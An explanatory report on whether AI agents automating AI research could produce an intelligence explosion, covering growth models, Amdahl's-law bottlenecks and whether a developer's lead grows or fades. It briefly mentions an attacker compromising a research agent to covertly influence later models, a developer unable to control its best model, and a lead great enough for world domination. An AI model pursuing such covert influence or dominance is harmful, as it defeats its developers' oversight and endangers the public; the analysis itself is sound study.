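# Autonomous AI agents and the competition to build more capable AI

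## What AI agents do and how they could give a developer an advantage

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, running code and reacting to the results. Frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable so far, sell agents to programmers, scientists and offices. They also use agents in-house, and one of the main uses is building the next model. These companies compete with one another, and the governments of the United States and China treat their progress as a matter of national strength.

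If agents make AI research faster, the company with the best agents might improve its models sooner than its rivals, use them to build better agents, and widen its lead. This would be a reason to race, which means accepting drawbacks such as less safety testing to be ahead. Whether it is a good reason depends on several separate claims.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company's staff worked with chatbots between 2023 and 2025. Staff asked for short pieces of code, copied the output into a text editor, ran it themselves, read the error message and asked again. Agents then began to write and edit whole files on their own. By mid-2026, agents were also running code and handing hours of work to other agents.

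A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model shows the difference between a chatbot and an agent. The model receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A chatbot could suggest a faster version of one function, but someone would then have to test it. An agent rewrites part of the program, runs it and times it. If the new version fails a check or is slower, the agent uses that result to guide its next attempt. If it is faster, the agent keeps the change and looks for another. The researcher gets back a faster program with a measured speed and a record of passed checks, and can confirm both by running it once.

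The task suits an agent because a computer can score each attempt without human help. Real work is often less tidy. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Nobody had told Claude where to look, but an engineer had chosen the problem, and success was easy to recognise.

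That division of labour is typical. When Anthropic classified the decisions in agentic coding sessions, it found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions.

### The six phases of AI research work

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* outlines the few large steps in making a frontier model. The company builds a very large computer and uses it to pretrain a model, training it to predict what comes next across an enormous body of data. Further techniques then draw out the pretrained model's latent abilities. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.

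The outline gives little detail about the staff's daily work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is much more detailed, dividing the work into more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry on the scheme, lists the categories as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. O\*NET itself is the American database of occupations and their tasks, but Epoch found its entry for computer scientists too vague for this purpose.

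Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at long tasks. Someone has to decide whether to give the idea people and chips that other ideas also need. The team designs an experiment, choosing which small models to train, what to compare, and what result would count as success. It writes the code and prepares the data, then runs the experiment. Epoch's list is most specific about this running stage, which includes tasks such as monitoring a training run for problems, fixing them, and keeping large clusters of chips busy. The team then analyzes the results to determine whether any improvement is real or due to chance. Finally, it shares the findings so that people can use them in the next decision.

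Epoch rates AI's contribution to each task from 0, where it adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic has adopted the scale for its own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 and was fully autonomous in none of it.

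Anthropic says people are better for now at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, while Claude matches or beats skilled researchers at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Agents are therefore strongest at building and running experiments, weaker at designing them, and weakest at these judgments. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had picked the question and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND Corporation paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no disclosed system in the industry that sets its own research agenda or designs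 its own successor.

In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the researchers described hypotheses as quick to produce and implementation as slow, and considered both crucial. On that account, agents can save most of the hours in a project, but people still choose which hypotheses to pursue, and that choice determines whether the hours were well spent. Anthropic argues that this matters less because breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, developers do not systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

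Epoch acknowledges that its list is limited because it describes how people do research. Agents may not need a memo summarizing the findings if they can pass information to one another in other ways, and future systems might make progress through methods that don't resemble the human research cycle.

### Good's argument and the meanings of recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines could take over the design of machines is much older than AI agents. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one. People now cite the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is an intellectual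 activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Most of this follows from the definition, but the last step does not. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, or progress may have to wait for something that intelligence alone does not supply, such as chips or data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise both objections in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good's argument also leaves out competition. If several companies reached ultraintelligence in the same month, there could be an intelligence explosion with no company in the lead. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, devoted a separate section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to whether an explosion would be local or distributed.

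Yudkowsky's writings also popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, and may be where it began. Its users agree that it means feedback from a model's capabilities to the making of better models. They disagree about how much feedback it takes, and researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what frontier models can do, have sorted the competing uses:

- **Any feedback at all.** METR places Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk here. In this sense RSI is years old. The computer scientist John Thickstun makes the point in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*: developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next.
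- **Feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth.** Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant, and super-exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. METR attributes this use to the researcher Nathan Lambert.
- **Full autonomy.** Favaro and Clark reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

Either of the last two can happen without the other. A fully autonomous research system might still slow down if new ideas became harder to find faster than the system became better at finding them, and growth could turn super-exponential while people still set the agenda. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid RSI as a technical term. They ask whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up progress even with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.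 They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Most writers use the term more loosely, to mean years of progress within months or less.

News coverage also reflects the confusion over the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to Anthropic's report that AI was helping to speed up AI research. Anthropic's own position was that it had not achieved RSI in Favaro and Clark's stricter sense. OpenAI has written of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems (quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*), and has also said that it does not know how to reach "full RSI" safely. These statements do not contradict one another when each is read with its own definition of RSI.

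### From faster research to a lasting advantage

The case for racing on account of agents is a chain of five claims:

1. Agents do more of the work of AI research.
2. Research speeds up.
3. Models improve faster.
4. The lead over rivals lasts.
5. The lead yields profit or power.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because each can fail while the ones before it hold.

Agents will stop taking over work if present training methods cannot produce judgement. They may also stop earlier, for reasons unrelated to ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish work that AI could do from work that it does, since regulation or slow adoption can keep people in jobs that AI could do. Security is another constraint, because a research agent inside a company has an insider's access to its most sensitive code and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised such an agent could subtly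 influence later AI systems.

Even if agents take over much of the work, research as a whole may speed up only a little. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If agents take over a share *p* of the working time and do it *s* times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With agents doing 80% of the work ten times as fast, the project runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only five times as fast, because the remaining fifth of the work would take just as long as before. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as agents produced more code, and staff had more new ideas than the company could pursue. Experiments also need chips, so an agent that thinks of a hundred good experiments still has to wait for the computing power to run them.

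Faster research, in turn, produces faster improvement only if discoveries keep their value. Some kinds of progress have a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that runs at 50% efficiency, which no amount of research can make more than twice as efficient. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the wider dispute. Pessimists point to scaling laws, under which each further step in reliability requires roughly ten times the computing power of the last. Optimists reply that researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, and that plenty of easy gains remain. Researchers use growth models to try to determine which effect is stronger.

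Whether a lead lasts depends partly on how one measures it. The *calendar lag* is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. The *capability gap* is how far apart their systems are at one moment. One convenient measure of capability is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. By Anthropic's account, it once doubled about every seven months and now doubles about every four. If a leader's agents can complete 12-hour tasks, the agents of a follower six months behind can complete tasks of about 6.6 hours at the older pace, but only about 4.2 hours at the newer one. The same calendar lag therefore means a larger capability gap at the newer pace. Conversely, a follower whose agents manage half the leader's task length would be about seven months behind at the older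 pace and about four months behind at the newer one. A report that followers are "catching up" may therefore be right about the calendar lag even if the capability gap has not narrowed.

Diffusion breaks this link because rivals can read published methods, imitate products, hire away staff, steal model weights, or buy access to the leader's agents and use them for their own research. The leader's special advantage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before others have access. To remove this advantage, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) proposed that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everybody else gets access. Rivals could then use the model to catch up, but the leader could not use it to extend its lead.

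A lasting lead can still be worth little. Agents might become excellent at speeding up training code, where a computer can check the answer, but improve far less at the harder-to-verify tasks that customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call this an acceleration in narrow but not broad capabilities. Close competition can push prices down until most of the benefit goes to users. Drug trials and elections run on schedules that a lead in AI does not change. And a developer that cannot control its best model may be unable to use it while still facing the danger it poses.

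### Companies and states

The chain applies to competition between companies and between states, and a lead can matter in one but not the other. Companies compete for customers, investment, researchers and chips. A lead of a few months may be enough to win a large contract. A company that falls behind loses sales, but it can often rent the leader's model in the meantime. States compete for military and economic strength, and they have tools that companies lack, such as export controls and the legal power to stop a training run. If one American company overtakes another, the balance between the United States and China may not change. A state's lead also has to last long enough for its armed forces, intelligence services or industry to put the better systems to use, which usually takes longer than signing up customers.

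The difference matters most when somebody proposes to slow down. A single company can pause at once, but Anthropic expects that this would mainly change who leads. A more effective pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and whoever continued in secret could take the lead. A government can impose the same rule on every company in its country, but no authority stands above rival states, so each state would have to rely on what it could verify for itself.

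## Growth models of AI speeding up AI research

Economists use growth models, which describe how research effort turns into better technology, to study how better AI speeds up AI research. When they apply these models to AI, they usually hold the number of chips fixed, because chip factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once. An intelligence explosion that needs no better or additional chips is called "software-driven".

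### The basic model and the meaning of r

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it becomes:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, which researchers usually measure by how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same result, A has tripled. L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At lower values, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

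As long as people do the research, a company has to hire to keep research effort, L, growing. If software, A, then improves at a steady rate, the growth in staff must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio, r, is called the returns to research effort. If r is 2, A doubles twice each time L doubles.

Full automation ties L to A. Suppose agents do all the research, and an improvement halves the computing power that each agent needs. The same chips can now run twice as many agents, so L doubles when A doubles. With A in place of L, and a new constant, the equation becomes:

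growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is larger than 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5. When A rises tenfold, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.6, or about 4, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Software then grows 1.58 times as fast, and the next tenfold rise takes less time. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75. The greater difficulty of finding ideas divides the growth rate by 6.3, and software grows 0.63 times as fast. It still improves, but each tenfold rise takes longer than the last.

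The size of the first jump in research speed, when agents replace people, does not depend on r. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. Agents use about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person one working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an expert-level agent would cost no more to run than today's agents. Frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers. With λ = 0.6, even a thousandfold larger workforce would make research 63 times as fast on the day of the switch. That figure is probably far too high, because the equation leaves out the chips that experiments need and doesn't limit how many researchers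 can usefully work at once.

The link between L and A is also less secure than the algebra suggests. It holds exactly if A measures how little compute a model needs to run. Most of the data instead measure how little compute a developer needs to train a model, and gains in training efficiency yield a more capable model, not more copies. A modeller then has to assume how many extra researchers a more capable model is worth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that ability and numbers are interchangeable in the basic model, so that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, views this limitation more favourably. He treats a model in which agents only become more numerous, a "labour explosion",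 as something of a lower bound, since developers could also use the agents to make their successors more intelligent.

### Estimating r from the history of AI

Past improvements in AI software offer evidence on r. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, examined computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research input by counting the papers published in each field, and output using existing estimates of how fast the field's software had become more efficient. They then used a statistical model to find a range of values for r that would fit both.

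The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues turned these estimates into a timetable. Averaging over the three fields gave them λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Because the difference is 0.39, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and so takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency. The second then takes about 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, software improves more than ten times as fast as at the start. They assume that r stays constant and that nothing else slows research. They also start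 from today's pace, which leaves out any jump when agents first replace people.

This timetable is less certain than the finding that r exceeds 1, because it depends on the difference between λ and β. The threshold depends only on their ratio, which the data determine more precisely than either exponent. Ho and Whitfill themselves call estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic, because they imply that twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast. If λ is 1 and β shrinks so that r stays the same, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. Software would also have to improve nearly 4,000-fold by then, instead of about 370-fold, and nobody knows whether that much improvement is possible.

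The underlying data have further problems. A count of papers on language models misses useful work done in other fields. The Transformer, for example, relies on "residual connections", an idea developed largely in computer vision. For output, researchers have only an average growth rate for software, so they assume constant progress, although reasoning models may have sped it up. Most estimates also leave out gains made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

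A more serious problem could instead make estimates of r too high. Developers enlarged their computers while they improved their software, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a handful of changes that pay off more at larger scales, and most software progress may come from better data. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips, which is the condition a software-driven explosion assumes.

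Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the growth of OpenAI's computing budget and staff instead of from counts of papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year. Computing power made up about two thirds of research spending. Weighting the two inputs accordingly gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. But OpenAI also benefits from academic research that it does not pay for. That research probably grew more slowly than the company did, so counting it would raise r. Historical data therefore put r close to 1, and whether the estimate is above or below 1 depends on the method.

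### Whether experiments need more chips

An automated workforce can grow as fast as its software improves, but the supply of chips for its experiments cannot. How much this matters depends on whether thinking and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a team short of chips can compensate by designing its experiments more carefully, choosing better ideas and testing them on small models. If they are complements, nobody can tell whether an idea works without running a large experiment, so additional agents mostly wait for computing power.

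Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort, however many agents a company runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with σ below 1, an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

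To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are probably substitutes. The simplest version of the analysis found this pattern, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

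The second version assumes that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, so it counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest training run. Computing power became cheaper per unit, but frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional researchers would contribute nothing without additional large experiments.

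Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right, and their data are too limited to show it. The headcounts do not separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and similar sources. They also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of the computing power used for training in every company and every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second result in particular, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later, very different estimate, in which 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong share would not affect the results if the true share had stayed constant over the years, but nobody outside the companies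 knows whether it did.

Even a value of σ between these extremes could rule out an explosion. At σ = 1, more agents always help, but only in proportion to labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, so they divide their estimates of r by three. This lowers the central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6, and only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1.

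A ceiling on the pace of progress can still be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a case of mild complementarity, with σ at about 0.83, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. That would still fit decades of progress at today's pace into a year, though it would not be an explosion in the mathematical sense.

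Much of the disagreement is over whether small experiments predict what works at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models with some success, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these methods. Innovations that help only in large training runs would be an obstacle, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips could not exploit them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because they expected to have ever more chips, and that with a fixed supply they might look for methods that suit smaller runs. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. This would test the question directly, although checking the results at frontier scale would require a frontier developer's computers.

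### Tasks that resist automation

The basic model assumes that agents do all the work. If they make only 90% of it ten times faster, the whole project becomes 5.3 times as fast, according to Amdahl's law. Making the agents a hundred times faster at the same tasks would raise this only to 9.2 times. Keeping them ten times faster but having them do 99% of the work would have the same effect. Both improvements together would make the project 50 times as fast.

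Tadepalli builds a growth model around these two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that agents can do at all, and efficiency is how much they produce on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and contribute less to each. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. An explosion does not require full automation, because although people always keep some tasks in this model, their share can shrink fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

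Tadepalli estimated how quickly capability grows by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range produced an explosion in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the weaker of the two factors in 80%. Agents that can do more kinds of research are therefore probably not enough for an explosion unless they also become cheaper to run fast enough. The model covers only the computing power that runs the agents, so a shortage of chips for experiments or training could still prevent an explosion where the simulation produces one.

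Uneven progress can also hold back the software the research produces. Suppose a model's training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and agents know how to improve only one of them. Even if they cut that stage's computing needs by a factor of a thousand, training as a whole would still need about half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates while the easy stage improves, then stalls once the other stage uses nearly all the computing power. They expect the largest gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

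These bottlenecks weaken if agents keep learning new tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth can still become explosive when automation spreads quickly enough. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Developers have begun to publish figures on the share of tasks AI performs, but Chan and colleagues found no data on which tasks are likely to stay difficult or how much they would constrain the rest.

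### Training time, parallel work and data

Frontier training runs can take three months or more. At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' timetable, software efficiency would double about every two weeks. If each new model still took three months to train, its software would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as its predecessor's to keep that pace. Developers could shorten the wait by improving a finished model with further training or better tools, or by making training itself more efficient, but nobody knows how much shorter it could get.

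Ord builds a model around this delay. The "generation time" is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that it helps to build. In the basic equation, improvements feed back without delay, so any r above 1 sends A to infinity at a definite date. Real improvements arrive in steps, and Ord proves that growth can then reach infinity by a definite date only if the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

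Suppose the first generation takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last. Infinitely many generations would then fit into two years. But if no generation can take less than three months, the developer reaches that limit with the third generation and produces four a year from then on. If each generation makes the software twice as good, it improves sixteenfold every year, compared with about sixfold at the 4.5-month pace. Progress would no longer accelerate unless each generation brought a larger improvement than the one before.

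Ord therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Growth would speed up while agents shorten the loop, continue at a high but steady rate once the loop cannot get any shorter, and level off as room for improvement runs out. The middle phase could still be harmful, since, as Ord points out, a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress each year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration once research becomes very fast. In its model, developers who share improvements can together sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone.

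Some research steps also have to happen in order. An exponent λ below 1 reduces the benefit of additional researchers but never caps it, so the basic equation allows a large enough workforce to make years of progress in an afternoon. Ho and Whitfill describe a version without this flaw, proposed by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI. It treats research effort and the current level of software as complements, so existing software limits how much a sudden large increase in agents can help, and the software has to improve before more agents become useful. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate, because the historical data contain no sudden large increase in researchers that would show where the limit lies.

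A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own training data by attempting problems and checking the answers. They can also do this in much of AI research, because an agent can test a change and measure the result. Biology often requires feedback from the physical world, which is slower and more expensive to get.

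Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, looked for data bottlenecks that could stop an explosion and remained sceptical that any would. One objection is that agents would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years to collect. Forethought replies that today's algorithms need this much data, but automated researchers could first develop better ones inside a data centre. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, answers in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that agents need data to learn to research new models in the first place. His objection applies mainly to the parts of research that are hard to score, such as choosing a promising direction. If agents can learn those from data they generate themselves, the bottleneck largely disappears.

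### How the 2026 models compare

Four models from 2026 reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about what can hold progress up.

| Model | Main assumptions | Result | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training compute is fixed; people, agents and experiments add up to one quantity of research effort | Feedback is too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, but getting stronger | How much research effort rises when models become more capable |
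| Davidson and colleagues | AI speeds up software, chips and the wider economy; human tasks do not choke growth | Automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth | How strong the bottlenecks are and how fast automation spreads |
| Tadepalli | Chips and staff are fixed; human tasks can hold up the rest | An explosion follows in 49% of simulations | How fast AI software becomes more efficient |
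| Ord | Improvements arrive one generation at a time | Growth can accelerate, but reaches infinity only if generation time shrinks towards zero | The shortest possible generation time |

The 13% in Davidson and colleagues' result looks surprisingly low given how much bottlenecks can limit automation. If human tasks held up the rest as strictly as in Amdahl's law, automating 13% of the work would speed it up by at most 15%, however fast the agents were. The main version of their model instead assumes that plentiful AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. It also includes more feedback loops than a model of software alone. Better software helps with chip design, better chips run more AI, and higher economic output pays for more of both.

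In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of their own work, Davidson and colleagues report that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns to research have historically diminished more slowly in hardware than elsewhere. In one simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks everywhere else leads to infinite output within six years. They stress that this version of the model omits bottlenecks, which they consider important to the economics of AI, and that growth only slightly above the threshold could take decades to become dramatic. The result is therefore better evidence of how much the extra feedback loops could add than of timing. Those loops are also slower because they require building chips.

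Cunningham and colleagues come closest to testing whether a self-sustaining acceleration is already under way. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. They put the return to research effort at 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore at least double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

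The best available comparison is between two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a more recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while the threshold of 15% would have required a gain of more than ninefold. The true figure is probably lower than 9%, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and their labour is only one input to research. But it is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

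The comparison also depends heavily on how fast software is assumed to improve. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain in efficiency each year, but they also list a newer estimate of tenfold for the whole process of making a model. If the gain is tenfold and research inputs grow at the same rate as before, the return to research effort rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%. That would suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun. If research inputs have also grown faster than threefold, as the recent surge in computing power for coding agents suggests, the threshold rises again.

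Tadepalli uses a different model and identifies the same unknown, the rate of efficiency progress. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

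Developers hold much of the information that would narrow this range. They know how much computing power they used to train their recent models, which outsiders have had to guess since 2024. They also know how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on running agents.

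## Economic models of whether a lead grows or fades

A growth model of a single research effort can show whether AI progress accelerates. To show who gains, a model must include at least two competitors and describe how the one behind learns from the one ahead.

### How a faster pace changes a lead

If a follower is three months behind when agents triple the speed of AI research, the effect on the lead depends on who gets the speedup and when.

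If the leader is three months ahead and each developer's pace triples when it reaches a certain capability, the leader works at the faster pace for three months before the follower speeds up too. The follower is then still three months behind, but those three months represent progress that used to take nine. Ord counts this wider gap among the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, and AI agents can triple the pace of progress. If only the leader speeds up, in a year it makes 36 months of progress at the old pace, while the follower makes 12, so the lead grows from three months to 27. If both speed up on the same day, perhaps because the follower can rent the leader's agents, the lead stays at three months of progress at the old pace, which the follower can now make in one month.

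Diffusion narrows the gap in the case where only the leader speeds up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so a follower that is further behind gains more from it. If both sides' own research runs at a constant speed, the gap settles at:

resting gap = (leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) / share of the gap closed each month

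Gan sets the share of the gap that copying closes each month at 10.6%. At that rate, a follower that keeps pace three months behind the leader gets about a third of its progress from copying. If the leader alone then triples its speed, the gap grows to about 17 months of progress at the old pace after a year, and eventually levels off near 22.

| Who becomes three times as fast | Gap after a year, in old-pace months | Calendar lag after a year |
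|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 months |
| Both, on the same day | 3 | 1 month |
| Both, each on reaching the same capability | 9 | 3 months |
| Only the leader, with diffusion at Gan's rate | 17 | 5.5 months |
| Only the leader, without diffusion | 27 | 9 months |

Gan did not measure the 10.6% figure but chose it to fit a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. Such diffusion helps a follower get close to the leader much faster than it helps the follower overtake the leader.

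### Decisive strategic advantage and the diffusion objection

A wide capability gap would matter most if the leader could use it to end the competition. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to allow complete world domination. An actor could have this advantage and choose not to use it.

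Like Good, Bostrom expects AI that improves AI to set off a feedback loop. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the book, says the loop starts at a "crossover" point, when much of the effort that improves an AI comes from the AI itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a current version of this view, the "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI systems alone determine the pace of research, whoever reaches that point first can make even a small lead insurmountable.

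If a follower crosses the same threshold three months after the leader and then speeds up in the same way, it stays three months behind, however wide the capability gap becomes. The lead is insurmountable only if the leader uses those three months to stop the follower from crossing the threshold, or is so far ahead in capability that it can defeat the follower outright.

Critics doubt that any developer could keep a lead for long. As Lawfare points out, Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Keeping research secret would prevent this, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that companies cannot, with current cybersecurity, stop a state from stealing their models. A thief able to run and improve a stolen model could erase most of a lead at once. The paper also argues that a lead would have to be very large to matter militarily,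 because military strength depends heavily on numbers of weapons such as drones, and nuclear weapons would still deter an attack.

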